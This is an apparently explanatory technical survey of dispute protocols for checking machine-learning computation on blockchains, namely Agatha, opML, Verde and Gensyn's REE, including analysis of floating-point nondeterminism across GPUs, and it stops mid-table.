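Optimistic rollups are also starting to adopt validity proofs, the method used by their main rival. Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum ZK Settlement Plan Could Cut Withdrawals From Days To Hours* describes work by Offchain Labs to add these proofs to BoLD, which would cut the wait for a withdrawal from seven days to a few hours while keeping the dispute game. When the article was published, the plan was not yet live and still needed a vote by the organisation that governs Arbitrum.

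On 8 January 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw outside TrueBit's dispute game. The theft took about 8,535 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth $26.6 million, as The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026) reported. Halborn, a security company, traced the loss to a five-year-old contract that sold TrueBit's own token. An error in the contract's price formula let the attacker buy an enormous number of tokens for almost nothing and sell them back at a profit. Teutsch and Reitwießner had said that one advantage of TrueBit was that anyone could inspect its interpreter on the blockchain, but the token contract's source code was not public.

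## Disputing a neural network's inference: Agatha and opML

The dispute machines that rollups use are too slow and too small for neural networks. Large networks are practical only because graphics processors (GPUs) do thousands of multiplications at once. A machine that a contract imitates step by step cannot use a GPU or even several processor cores.

In *Agatha*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured part of this slowdown on VGG16, a network that classifies images. Multi-threaded code classified an image in 0.076 seconds on a computer with 24 virtual processor cores. Fast native code limited to a single thread took 0.439 seconds, about the best that any single-threaded machine could do. For three image classifiers, they estimated that Arbitrum's machine would take at least 602 times as long on average as their multi-threaded version. They based this estimate on the measured speeds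 of Ethereum's instructions, with integer arithmetic replacing the floating-point arithmetic that Ethereum lacks, and didn't run the networks on Arbitrum's machine. At that rate, an answer that takes ten seconds on ordinary hardware would take about 100 minutes in a dispute.

Memory is the other limit. Conway, So and colleagues (2024) point out in *opML* that a 32-bit MIPS machine can hold at most 4 GB, while their example, the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's language model LLaMA, takes about 26 GB. (They describe the weights as 64-bit numbers, but 26 GB is the size of 7 billion 32-bit numbers.) Optimism has since replaced the 32-bit Cannon with a 64-bit version, which can address far more memory and run several threads. But according to *Cannon Fault Proof VM*, documentation from Base, another rollup, the new version imitates a computer with a single processor, so the threads have to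 take turns and don't make it faster.

The parties can avoid most of this overhead by disputing operators, which they can run on their usual hardware. But a contract cannot execute a whole operator. Zheng and colleagues estimate that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 integer matrices would take over 3 billion gas, which would fill 50 blocks at Ethereum's present limit. Agatha and opML therefore both use two games. The operator game finds the disputed operator, and a second game finds a single disputed step inside it.

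### Agatha: from an operator to a single multiplication

Zheng and colleagues describe Agatha as the first practical system for checking neural networks with a contract on public Ethereum. Its smallest step is a basic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The contract can execute 18 kinds of basic operation, including floating-point ones that it builds from integer instructions.

Suppose the disputed operator multiplies the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the vector (5, 6). Agatha writes this as a list of basic operations:

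1. 1 × 5 = 5
2. 2 × 6 = 12
3. 3 × 5 = 15
4. 4 × 6 = 24
5. 5 + 12 = 17
6. 15 + 24 = 39

Each party keeps two Merkle trees over the list. One holds the instruction for each entry, such as "add the results of entries 1 and 2", and the parties agree on this tree before any dispute. The other holds the actual numbers that went into each entry, such as "5 + 12", but not the results.

Suppose the provider got 13 for entry 2 and therefore posted 18 instead of 17. The parties' trees of numbers match for the first four entries, because both multiplied 2 by 6 in entry 2, but differ at entry 5, where the challenger has "5 + 12" and the provider has "5 + 13". The game finds this entry, and the recipe shows that the disputed number came from entry 2. The provider must reveal entry 2 with its Merkle proof. The referee multiplies 2 by 6, gets 12, and rules against the provider.

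Playing this game over a whole network would require a very long list. For VGG16, which has 186 operators but 30 billion basic operations, the list would take more than 600 GB of memory. In Agatha, the parties instead run whole operators at full speed and compare their inputs to find the operator in dispute, then write out the list only for that operator. To make this possible, the recipe for the whole network identifies each operator by the root of its own list, so that a name such as "matrix multiplication" stands for one exact sequence of calculations.

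Agatha's trees have 32 branches at each node, so two rounds are enough to find the disputed operator in VGG16, and at most seven more to find the disputed basic operation within it. Zheng and colleagues tried between 2 and 64 branches and found that 32 used the least gas. A wider tree takes fewer rounds, but the contract has to check more hashes in each round.

They report the following gas costs:

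| Action | Gas |
|---|---|
| Installing the contracts, once | 4.8 million |
| Posting a result that nobody disputes | 63,000 |
| The most expensive dispute, over VGG16 | about 1.8 million |
| Running VGG16 inside a contract (estimate) | about 90 billion |

The most expensive dispute would take up about 3% of a present-day Ethereum block. Off the blockchain, Agatha's versions of the three networks ran on average 3.0% slower than the ordinary ones, including the time to hash the output. The overhead was 6.6% for MobileNet, the smallest network, and 1.3% for VGG16.

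These results come from ordinary processors and a simulated Ethereum, and Agatha covers only inference. VGG16's file is 133 MB, whereas the company's 8-billion-parameter model takes 32 GB, about 240 times as much. Zheng and colleagues also prove that an honest party wins if four ways of running the network agree to the last bit: the fast run, the operator-by-operator run, the list of basic operations and the contract. To make them agree, they converted the heaviest operators to integer arithmetic, which gives the same sum in any order, but they could only test the agreement, not prove it. They found no mismatch in about 7,500 awkward floating-point cases and more than 1,000 random ones on several processors. Conway and colleagues could not compare opML's speed with Agatha's because Agatha's code was not public.

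### opML: from an operator to a processor instruction

Agatha's contract can check only arithmetic. Generating text with a language model also involves splitting the prompt into tokens, running the network repeatedly and storing results between runs. Conway and colleagues wanted opML to cover this work and other kinds of machine learning, such as decision trees, so its referee emulates a general-purpose MIPS processor. Part of the referee's code comes from Cannon.

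A job in opML goes through these steps:

1. A customer posts a request on the blockchain. The provider runs the model on its own hardware and posts the result. Providers and challengers both put up a bond.
2. A challenger reruns the job and, if its result differs, opens a dispute before the challenge window closes.
3. The parties play the operator game. The state after each operator is the computation graph with all the results so far filled in. The challenger posts its state at the midpoint and the provider agrees or disagrees, until they have found one operator whose input they accept and whose output they dispute.
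4. The parties compile that operator into MIPS instructions and set up the machine's memory.
5. They play the instruction game, which works in the same way, until one instruction is left.
6. The contract executes that instruction with the help of Merkle proofs.

Step 4 needs care because a state is a collection of tensors in the operator game but the memory of a MIPS machine in the instruction game. If a dishonest party could choose that memory freely, it could give the operator a different input, calculate correctly from there and win. opML therefore requires the parties to start with an empty memory, load the program, and write the Merkle root of the agreed tensors into the input area. Recomputing the hash of this memory on Ethereum would cost too much gas, so the contract checks a zero-knowledge proof that the memory is correct. This proof covers only the preparation of the memory, whereas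 a full validity proof would also have to cover the operator's calculation.

The end of the instruction game needs a similar check. The machine writes the operator's output to another fixed area of memory, and a Merkle proof shows that this area contains the output claimed in the operator game. Otherwise, a provider that had claimed a wrong output could compute the correct one in the instruction game and win the dispute.

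The machine is still limited to 4 GB of memory, stored as a Merkle tree with 27 levels above 32-byte leaves. opML runs a 26 GB model within this limit through lazy loading, which brings in data only when the program needs it. Memory at first contains only keys, each identifying data stored outside the machine. To load weights, the program writes their key into one area of memory, and the data appear in another. When it no longer needs the weights, it frees the space. The Merkle root in the input area is one of these keys, so it also determines which tensors the machine loads. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes only 67 MB at four bytes per number, so a single operator can easily fit in memory even if the whole model cannot.

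### What the operator game saves

Suppose a network has n operators and the slow machine needs m instructions for each. A single game over all the instructions takes log₂(n·m) rounds. Two games, one over the operators and one over the disputed operator's instructions, take log₂ n + log₂ m rounds, which is the same number before rounding. The operator game reduces the work the parties must do in the slow machine, but not the number of rounds.

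Take n = 2,000, which is within the range Yao and colleagues found in their four models, and m = 1 billion. Applying a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix to one token takes about 17 million multiplications and as many additions, so a billion instructions allows roughly 60 for each multiplication-addition pair.

| | One game over instructions | Operator game, then instruction game |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 41 | 11 + 30 = 41 |
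| Instructions run in the slow machine | 2 trillion | 1 billion |
| Storage, with one 32-byte hash per step | 64 terabytes | 32 gigabytes |

Conway and colleagues give the storage as m + n for the operator game and m·n for the single game. A party could save this space in either game by recomputing states when it needs them, but in the single game it would have to recompute them in the slow machine. If the machine executed 100 million instructions a second, one forward pass would take five and a half hours and one operator would take ten seconds. A 300-token reply needs 300 passes, which would take 69 days. In the operator game, the longer reply adds nine rounds, and the parties still run only one operator in the slow machine.

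Conway and colleagues claim that the parties' computation becomes faster by a factor α, the speed of a GPU or parallel processor relative to the slow machine. That leaves out the final operator, which the parties still have to run slowly. If this operator makes up a share s of the network's work, the speed-up is

1 / (1/α + s)

With 2,000 equal operators and α = 100, the speedup is 95, close to the claimed figure. But Zheng and colleagues found that the largest operators in their networks were several orders of magnitude bigger than the smallest, and a cheating party can choose which one to falsify. If the largest operator makes up a tenth of the work and the dispute is over that operator, an honest party's speedup is less than tenfold, however fast its GPU is.

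When a model reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens in one pass, the matrix operator in the example needs a thousand times as many instructions and would take almost three hours to run. To handle operators this large, Conway and colleagues expect to add a third game that divides an operator into smaller pieces. They also propose letting the contract accept a zero-knowledge proof for many instructions at once. If one proof covered a million instructions and each round split the dispute into 32 parts, the dispute would take five rounds instead of 41. They have not tested either extension.

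### What the tests covered

The paper on opML contains no experiments, but Conway and Yao report timings in *opML is All You Need*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. On a PC, they ran a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using only the slow machine. Running the network took less than a second, and the whole dispute took less than a minute. They then used both games to dispute an inference by the 26 GB LLaMA model on a PC without a GPU, which took less than 20 minutes. This is good evidence that lazy loading works, since the model was more than six times the size of the slow machine's memory.

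Both disputes ran in a local test environment, where neither party has to wait for a public blockchain. On Ethereum, which adds a block about every 12 seconds, 41 rounds with two moves each would take at least 16 minutes even if both parties always answered immediately. Conway and Yao don't break down their 20 minutes, so it is unclear how much of that time the slow machine took.

Conway and colleagues did not test opML on a GPU, although the design depends on one for its largest savings. According to the roadmap in ORA's public code repository, *OPML* (2023), GPU support was still in progress and work on training had not begun. Conway and colleagues describe opML as one source program compiled twice, but their example of matrix multiplication consists of two separately written functions, one for GPUs and one for MIPS. Both use integers, which avoids differences in rounding, but someone still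 has to make sure that every such pair gives the same results.

How long a customer must wait is also undecided. Conway and Yao expected a challenge window of less than 10 minutes, arguing that a model's output needs less protection than the money in a rollup. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, criticise opML for a window of "typically 7 days", the usual figure for rollups. Their company, DGrid AI, proposes a rival scheme that relies mainly on trusted hardware. It would settle disputes in much the same way as opML, narrowing them first to a layer of the network and then to a matrix multiplication. A challenger that already had the model could check a short answer within ten minutes. In Conway and Yao's demonstration, a PC loaded LLaMA 2 in 10 seconds and wrote a paragraph in two minutes. But a window that short lacks the protection that a week provides against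 an attacker who delays the challenger's messages.

The design also leaves open how challengers get the input. One reader of the forum post pointed out that a provider could post a false result with only the Merkle root of the machine's memory, keep the input secret and wait for the window to close. Conway and Yao acknowledged the problem and thought publishing small inputs on Ethereum would be practical, but they had not settled on a method for large inputs or for models that users upload. Because challengers must see the input, opML cannot keep a customer's prompt private from them.

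### ORA's oracle and its disputes

The company behind opML, first called Hyper Oracle and later ORA, published opML's code with a script that runs a complete dispute over the digit classifier on a simulated blockchain. It also built an "onchain AI oracle" on opML. According to ORA's announcement, *OAO*, a smart contract can use the oracle to send a prompt to LLaMA 2 or to the image generator Stable Diffusion. ORA proposed uses such as games, prediction markets and digital collectibles. When the oracle reached Ethereum's main network, Blockworks' *ORA’s on-chain AI oracle is now available on Ethereum mainnet* noted its weaker security assumptions.

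The oracle delivers an answer as soon as a node posts it, while the challenge window is still open. Anyone can challenge the answer, and if the challenge succeeds, the oracle replaces it on the blockchain and sends the new one to the customer's contract. A contract that has already paid out money based on the first answer may be unable to recover the money. Developers who want the protection of the dispute game therefore have to make their contracts wait until the window closes.

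The paper and ORA's announcement and code repository document only test disputes, none over a real customer's request. Nobody may have posted a false answer, or nobody may have rerun the answers to check.

According to a warning in the repository, nobody has audited the code and it should not be used to secure any money. As of May 2025, the last recorded change was on 11 December 2024. Linea's *ORA*, a guide for developers on another rollup, was still online in August 2026 with instructions for calling the oracle. The guide may be out of date, though, and it is unclear whether ORA still runs the oracle or whether anyone checks its answers.

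## Disputing a training run: the Verde protocol

Agatha and opML settle disputes about running a finished network, whose weights stay fixed. Training changes the weights at every step, and each step needs the weights from the previous one. The company in the example ordered 1,000 steps, but a training run can take far more. OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, had gone through 1.9 million by the checkpoint that *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) uses as a comparison.

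Training also has a larger state than inference. During inference, one commitment to the weights lasts for the whole run, and only the intermediate results change between operators. During training, the weights and optimizer state also change, and together they take up 96 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter model. The referee must also be able to check the operators of the backward pass and the optimizer.

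Finding the disputed training step first, then looking at operators only within that step, takes less work than bisecting the whole run as a single list of operators. If each training step had 10,000 operators, the company's order would contain 10 million, and bisecting the list would take only 24 rounds. But each party would have to hash the results of all 10 million operators during the run, or rerun much of the job during the dispute.

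Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, designed a game that does the first half of this. The provider and an auditor each train the model, save checkpoints at the same intervals, and put their hashes into a Merkle tree. If the two roots differ, the auditor descends the tree to find two neighbouring checkpoints, the earlier of which matches the provider's while the later does not. A provider that refuses to reveal part of its tree in time fails the audit. Srivastava and colleagues tested the scheme on an image classifier with 23 million parameters and on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

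If the dispute goes to a referee, the referee has to rerun the training between those two checkpoints, which takes at least one full step. That is easy for GPT-2 but hard for the company's model. Arun and colleagues could not train an 8-billion-parameter model in 32-bit precision on any of their GPUs, the largest of which had 80 gigabytes of memory. Their protocol, Verde, therefore continues the search inside the disputed step until the referee has at most one operator to run.

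### Finding the step

Verde consists of two games. The step game, which Arun and colleagues call Phase 1, finds a training step whose starting checkpoint both providers accept but whose result they dispute. The operator game, or Phase 2, then finds the first operator in that step on which the providers differ.

Suppose the company hires Provider A, which is honest, and Provider B, which stops after step 600 and delivers that checkpoint as the result of step 1,000. Each provider has to save ten checkpoints, one after every hundredth step, and post a hash for each. B therefore has to make up the hashes for steps 700 to 1,000. The step game goes as follows:

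1. The hashes match up to step 600 and differ at step 700. Both providers reload their checkpoint for step 600 and run steps 601 to 700 again, posting a hash after every tenth step.
2. The new hashes differ at step 610. The providers run steps 601 to 610 again and post a hash after each one.
3. The hashes differ at step 601. Both providers accept the checkpoint after step 600, so the dispute is now about a single training step.

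If B computed steps 601 to 650 honestly at this point and posted the correct hashes, the game would only find a later step.

### What the checkpoint hash covers

Hashing only the weights and the optimizer state would let a provider make one claim in the step game and a different one in the operator game.

Take a network with one weight, w = 2, and a fixed layer that adds 1 to its input. The training example has the input 3 and the desired output 8. The backward pass computes the gradient, the rate at which the squared error changes as the weight grows, and the optimizer subtracts a tenth of the gradient from the weight. The training step then has five operators:

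| Operator | What it does | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiply the weight by the input | 2 and 3 | 6 |
| 2 | Add 1 | output of operator 1 | 7 |
| 3 | Subtract the desired output | output of operator 2, and 8 | −1 |
| 4 | Gradient: 2 × error × input | output of operator 3, and 3 | −6 |
| 5 | New weight: old weight − 0.1 × gradient | 2, and output of operator 4 | 2.6 |

Suppose both providers accept the starting weight 2, but after the step A claims 2.6 and B claims 2.9. If these claims were hashes of the weight alone, B could enter the operator game with the same correct list of five operators as A. The referee would find no difference between the two lists and have nothing to execute, even though B's claim is false.

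Verde prevents this by deriving the checkpoint hash from a record of the step. For each operator, the provider records what the operator does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. It then hashes each record, builds a Merkle tree over these hashes, and posts the root in the step game. Since the fifth record contains the hash of the new weight, the root also commits the provider to the starting state of the next step.

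At the start of the operator game, each provider sends the hashes of all its records in order, and the referee recomputes the root from them. A provider whose list does not lead to the root it posted earlier has contradicted itself. Two different roots can't come from the same list, so the lists must differ somewhere, and the referee looks for the first difference. For a step with 10,000 operators, the list takes 320 kilobytes, and a client can receive it in one message. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a version with more rounds and shorter messages, which joins the roots of all the steps in a higher Merkle tree and uses bisection at both levels. (Gensyn is the company where most of Verde's designers work.)

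Provider B stopped after step 600. If it made up the root for step 601, it has no list of records that leads to that root. If it reused the root from step 600, it can produce a list, but the records contain the weights and training data of step 600 instead of step 601.

### How the referee decides

Once the referee finds the first record that differs, each provider reveals its version. The two versions can differ in the graph structure (the operator or its connections), an input hash, or an output hash.

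Suppose B skips the layer that adds 1 to save work. B's second record then contains the subtraction, while A's contains the addition. The referee looks up the second operator in the graph the client specified, finds the addition, and rules against B without calculating anything.

Suppose that B keeps the graph but swaps the training data, using 4 as the input instead of 3. Someone planting a backdoor would swap a few chosen examples this way. The first records of A and B then have the same operator but different hashes for one input. The client's order determines which examples belong to which step, so if the referee holds a Merkle root over the examples in sequence, it can ask both providers to prove that their input belongs to that step, which only A can do.

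The referee handles a disputed weight or optimizer value in much the same way, except that the proof refers to the previous step's checkpoint, which both providers have accepted. The referee checks that the value appears there as an output. In the toy example, the fifth operator's record contains the hashes of the old weight, 2, and the new one, 2.6, and the next step must start from 2.6.

An input can also come from an earlier operator in the same step. Suppose both providers recorded −1 as the error in their third records, but B's fourth record gives the hash of −2 as the error. The referee opens the third record, which both providers accept because it comes before their first difference, and sees that B is wrong. If the referee had chosen a later difference, the providers might also have disagreed about the record that supplied the input.

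The referee only has to run an operator itself when the two providers agree on the operator and all its inputs but report different outputs. Suppose provider B claims that 2 × 3 = 5. The referee asks for the two inputs, checks them against the hashes that both providers recorded, multiplies them, and rules against B.

In a real network, this multiplication would usually be a matrix product. For a batch of eight texts of 2,048 tokens each, multiplying by a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix takes about 275 billion multiplications. The referee would need to download 335 megabytes of inputs. An office computer doing 10 billion multiplications a second would finish the matrix product in about half a minute.

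The optimizer's update of the vocabulary table may be more awkward. In an 8-billion-parameter model of the Llama 3 family, this table holds 4,096 numbers for each of 128,256 tokens. The update needs the table, its gradient and the optimizer's two numbers per weight. Together these total 8.4 gigabytes, which would take 11 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second. Arun and colleagues note that the providers can split an operator into smaller ones and continue the game. Splitting would be easy here, because the update of one weight does not depend on the others.

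### How many checkpoints to save

A provider that saves more checkpoints during the original run has less to rerun in a dispute. With N checkpoints, evenly spaced, the first comparison narrows the dispute to 1/N of the run. The providers rerun that part and save N new checkpoints along the way, which narrows the dispute to 1/N² of the run, and so on. In total they rerun

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

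of the job. In the example with ten checkpoints, A reran 100 steps and then 10. It has to run step 601 once more to recover the tensors for the operator game, which makes 111 steps, or 11.1% of the order.

At 96 gigabytes and about 15 seconds of hashing per checkpoint, the figures for the company's model are:

| Checkpoints per level | Share of the job to rerun, at most | Storage | Hashing during the original run |
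|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 192 GB | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 11.1% | 960 GB | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 | 5.3% | 1.9 TB | 5 minutes |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.6 TB | 25 minutes |

The hashing times are too low because Verde's records also need hashes of the step's gradients and intermediate results. The storage figures hold for the whole dispute, since a provider can delete old checkpoints once the game moves to a shorter stretch of training. But it has to keep the original checkpoints for as long as a dispute is possible.

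Arun and colleagues call the overhead light for providers, who only have to store and hash checkpoints. That is fair for computation, but whether nearly two terabytes of storage per job is light depends on how many jobs a provider has open at once. Fine-tuning with LoRA needs far less storage, because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. If the added weights amount to 1% of the model, 100 checkpoints fit into 100 gigabytes.

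Rerun time also matters because the referee has to set deadlines that an honest provider can meet. For a job that took 30 days, the reruns take up to 38 hours with 20 checkpoints per level and about seven hours with 100. A provider can't speed this up by splitting the disputed steps across several machines, because each step needs the result of the one before.

### What the client has to pay and reveal

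The client pays for at least two full training runs, even if there is no dispute. The runs must also produce bitwise identical results. Arun and colleagues wrote a library of reproducible operators, RepOps, to make this possible, but it made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 67% slower on the faster of the two GPUs tested. At that speed, two runs cost as much as 3.3 ordinary ones.

To reduce computation, Gensyn suggests having a second provider rerun only one interval between checkpoints, chosen at random after the trainer has committed to its results. The penalty would then have to be heavy enough to deter cheating, because an honest verifier would usually miss an error confined to one interval.

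The client must also settle the computation graph before the job starts, since the referee compares the providers' records with it. This is difficult because software that prepares a network for a GPU usually rewrites the graph. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* gives the example of a single operator that the company's compiler may turn into a transposition, a matrix multiplication and an addition. The compiler labels each of the three with the original operator's number, so the referee can trace a dispute back to the graph everyone agreed on.

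Both providers need all the training data, so the company in the example would have to show its correspondence to two data centres instead of one, and possibly to the referee as well. Verde also accepts whatever data the client supplies. If someone had planted a backdoor in the data before the company sent it, two honest providers would both reproduce it exactly, and there would be no dispute.

A smart contract can't yet serve as Verde's referee, because Arun and colleagues left a version that could run on Ethereum to future work. Their announcement of Verde mentions a jury of verifiers as an alternative. But if the jurors vote on the disputed operator, a correct ruling requires most of them to be honest, whereas Verde needs only one honest provider.

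### Training on many GPUs

The 2025 version of Verde guarantees identical results only when each provider uses a single GPU. This excludes most large models, which people train on many GPUs at once. Typically, each GPU computes a gradient on its own share of the examples, and the cluster adds the gradients before updating the weights. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Two honest providers, one with 8 GPUs and the other with 48, would then end up with different weights.

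Donaghy and colleagues, a group at Gensyn that includes several of Verde's designers, have since dealt with this for one model. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 48 GPUs in six servers. The GPUs in each server add their gradients in a fixed order, and the servers then combine their sums in fixed pairs. A single GPU can later process all 48 shares in turn and add their gradients in the same order, reproducing the cluster's result to the last bit. The order of the training examples also does not depend on the number of GPUs. Engineering problems interrupted the run several times, and restarting from saved checkpoints let the team check that repeated steps gave the same hashes as before.

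The cluster hashed its state after each of the 80,957 training steps. Each hash took about 6 seconds, adding up to about 5.6 of the 27.8 days of training. Hashing took up 21.4% of the time per step with six servers, but would have taken up 4.9% with one, because adding servers sped up the training but not the hashing. Donaghy and colleagues did the hashing outside the GPUs, and expect to remove nearly all of this time by moving it onto them.

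The training run saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. Each checkpoint takes about 16 gigabytes, for a total of roughly 13 terabytes. With a hash for every step, two parties who had both completed the run could find the disputed step by comparing their lists of hashes, each 2.6 megabytes. They would then rerun at most 100 steps, about 0.1% of the run, to reach that step.

Open-1B doesn't include such a game, however. It hashes the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients, but not the output of every operator. To play the operator game, the parties would also need Verde's records, which would have to cover the operators on all 48 GPUs and the additions between GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues instead ask volunteers to replay single steps and compare the hashes. Judging by the speed they measured on one server, a single GPU of the same type would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step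 and almost two and a half years to replay the whole run.

Reproducible training on a cluster is still slow. Without the hashing, Open-1B's software ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao et al., 2026) reports a much smaller slowdown for training with 4-bit numbers, 11.8% to 60.5% for larger inputs. Its results were identical on AMD and NVIDIA hardware and with different ways of dividing the work among GPUs, although those runs lasted only 200 steps.

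### Verde in use

Gensyn states that Verde is "already deployed in Judge", its system for using AI models to evaluate the output of other models. Gensyn announced Judge on 27 August 2025 as part of its test network. In the first application, AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem as evidence arrived piece by piece, and Judge decided which answer was right. The company says anyone can verify these rulings, but Judge produces them by inference, so this use doesn't test the part of Verde that deals with training. The betting models came from RL Swarm, another Gensyn project, which the company has since archived and no longer actively maintains.

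Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues presented a later version of their work, *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators*, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, where it won the best poster award. Gensyn's current product for outside users, REE, builds on the reproducible operators. It runs a model and issues a receipt that ties the output to the model, the prompt and the settings. As Ortega, Decker and Boneville explain in *Introducing REE*, another party can verify the receipt by running the same job on its own hardware. This requires no second provider or referee, but the verifier must be able to run the whole model.

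REE is only for inference, and parts of it are proprietary, as are the reproducible operators behind Open-1B. An auditor who replays a step therefore relies on Gensyn's software to check a result that the same software produced, and an error in it could affect both runs in the same way. Updates can also break the comparison. Gensyn warns in its documentation that some receipts from earlier versions of REE may fail verification under version 0.8.0, because the last digits of one operator's results have since changed.

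## Why honest machines disagree, and how to make them agree bit for bit

The proof that the honest party wins assumes that all honest machines get the same result to the last bit. Different types of GPU often get different results even when they work correctly, because they add numbers in different orders and round after each addition.

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant decimal digits and an exponent, which sets the position of the decimal point. Near 10⁸, the numbers that this format can hold are 8 apart. Adding 1 to −10⁸ should give −99,999,999, but the computer has to round this to the nearest number it can store, which is −10⁸ again. The sum of 10⁸, −10⁸ and 1 therefore depends on which addition comes first:

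- (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0

Both answers comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

Each entry of a matrix product is such a sum, with 4,096 terms if the matrices are 4,096 numbers wide. A single thread would need 4,095 additions in a row, but many threads could add pairs, then pairs of subtotals, and finish in 12 rounds. GPUs mix the two methods, and different mixtures can produce different rounding errors.

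### How the referee convicts an honest provider

Suppose providers A and B are both honest but use different GPUs, and one operator in their job adds the three numbers above. A gets 1 and B gets 0. Their hashes differ, so the dispute game leads to this operator, where they agree on the inputs but not on the output. The referee adds the numbers in whatever order its program uses. If it gets 1, B loses its bond even though it made no mistake.

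Rounding differences can also let a cheater win. Suppose B stops after step 600 of the company's 1,000 training steps, but the two GPUs already round differently in step 1. The game finds the difference in step 1, so the referee never checks step 601. B wins if its GPU happens to round step 1 the same way as the referee's computer.

The same language model often produces different text on different GPUs. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three language models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, always choosing the most probable next token. Depending on the model and the test, 31% to 100% of the questions produced different text on at least two of the GPUs. A rounding difference changes the text only where two tokens are almost equally probable, but the rest of the answer can then differ too. In *Understanding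 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found this especially pronounced in models that write out long chains of reasoning.

Training also gives different results on different GPUs. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same image classifier on three types of GPU, with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. The three trained models classified 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7% of the test images correctly.

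### Where the different orders come from

NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, contains many kernels (programs that run on a GPU) for the same matrix multiplication and chooses one according to the GPU and the shape of the matrices. Many of these kernels use tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. NVIDIA doesn't document how tensor cores round, and Cooper and colleagues note that the rounding differs from one GPU generation to the next.

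The shape of the matrices depends on how many requests the provider processes together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, shows the effect. The company's researchers sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times, always choosing the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

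The researchers traced this to changes in server load. The kernels gave the same result whenever they received the same batch, but the batch size varied with the load, which changed the order of the additions. A challenger who reruns a single prompt on the same GPU model as the provider may therefore still get a different result.

Some kernels can give different results in two runs on the same machine because they use atomic adds. In an atomic add, each thread adds its subtotal to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change. According to Thinking Machines, running a language model normally involves no atomic adds, but Cankaya (2026) found them in one kernel for models with weights compressed to small integers (*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). Some kernels for the backward pass of training also use them.

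### Fixed-point numbers and software floats

One remedy is to avoid floating-point numbers. A fixed-point format stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as 1/65,536. As in Agatha, integer sums are then the same in any order, as long as the total fits. Products still need rounding, but the order of the additions still doesn't matter if the kernel rounds each product separately. Conway and colleagues use this approach in opML. They expect a minimal loss of accuracy but did not measure it.

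The drawback of fixed-point arithmetic is its narrow range. With units of 1/65,536, a 32-bit number can reach about 32,768 but can't represent anything between 0 and 0.000015. In training, a gradient of 0.001 multiplied by a learning rate of 0.0001 (the factor that sets the size of each update) gives a change of 0.0000001, which rounds to zero and leaves the weight unchanged. Gensyn says this limited range is why fixed-point verification doesn't extend to training.

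A much wider format would solve the range problem. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,098-bit accumulators that can add any 64-bit floating-point numbers and round only at the end. These take several times the work of ordinary addition.

opML also uses software floats, a library that carries out each floating-point operation with integer instructions. Every processor then rounds a given operation in the same way, including the simple machine that the referee imitates. But software floats still round after each addition, so the sum of 10⁸, −10⁸ and 1 can still be 1 or 0. The fast version of the program and the version for the referee must also add in the same order.

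### Fixing the order of operations

RepDL, a library that Microsoft published in 2023, keeps floating-point numbers and fixes the order instead. Arun and colleagues believe it was the first open-source library to do so, and they extended the approach to language models in RepOps. Their matrix product multiplies an M-by-K matrix A by a K-by-N matrix B:

```
for i = 1 to M:            any order
    for j = 1 to N:        any order
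        sum = 0
        for k = 1 to K:    always in this order
            sum = sum + A[i][k] × B[k][j]
        C[i][j] = sum
```

The GPU can compute different entries of C at the same time because they don't affect each other, but the additions within an entry must run one after another. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices gives 16.8 million entries, enough to occupy every core. Multiplying a single row by such a matrix gives only 4,096 entries, which would leave more than half the cores idle on a GPU with 10,752, such as NVIDIA's A40. This is why RepOps does worse on small matrices. It added about 200% to the running time for matrices of size 256.

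Besides fixing the order of additions, machines must agree on whether to multiply and add in one instruction. Many processors can do this, and it rounds once instead of twice. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.0088 in one instruction. With separate instructions, the product 5.6088 first rounds to 5.61, and the result is 0.01. Machines also need the same implementation of functions such as exponentials and cosines, because IEEE 754 does not specify how to round them.

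Random numbers can also differ between GPU types, even with the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues found that the standard PyTorch function gave identical random integers on five GPU types only when it generated at most 40,960 at a time. They solved this by generating longer lists in pieces.

Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with PyTorch's usual kernels. The figures are the extra time that RepOps took, so 100% means twice as long:

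| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
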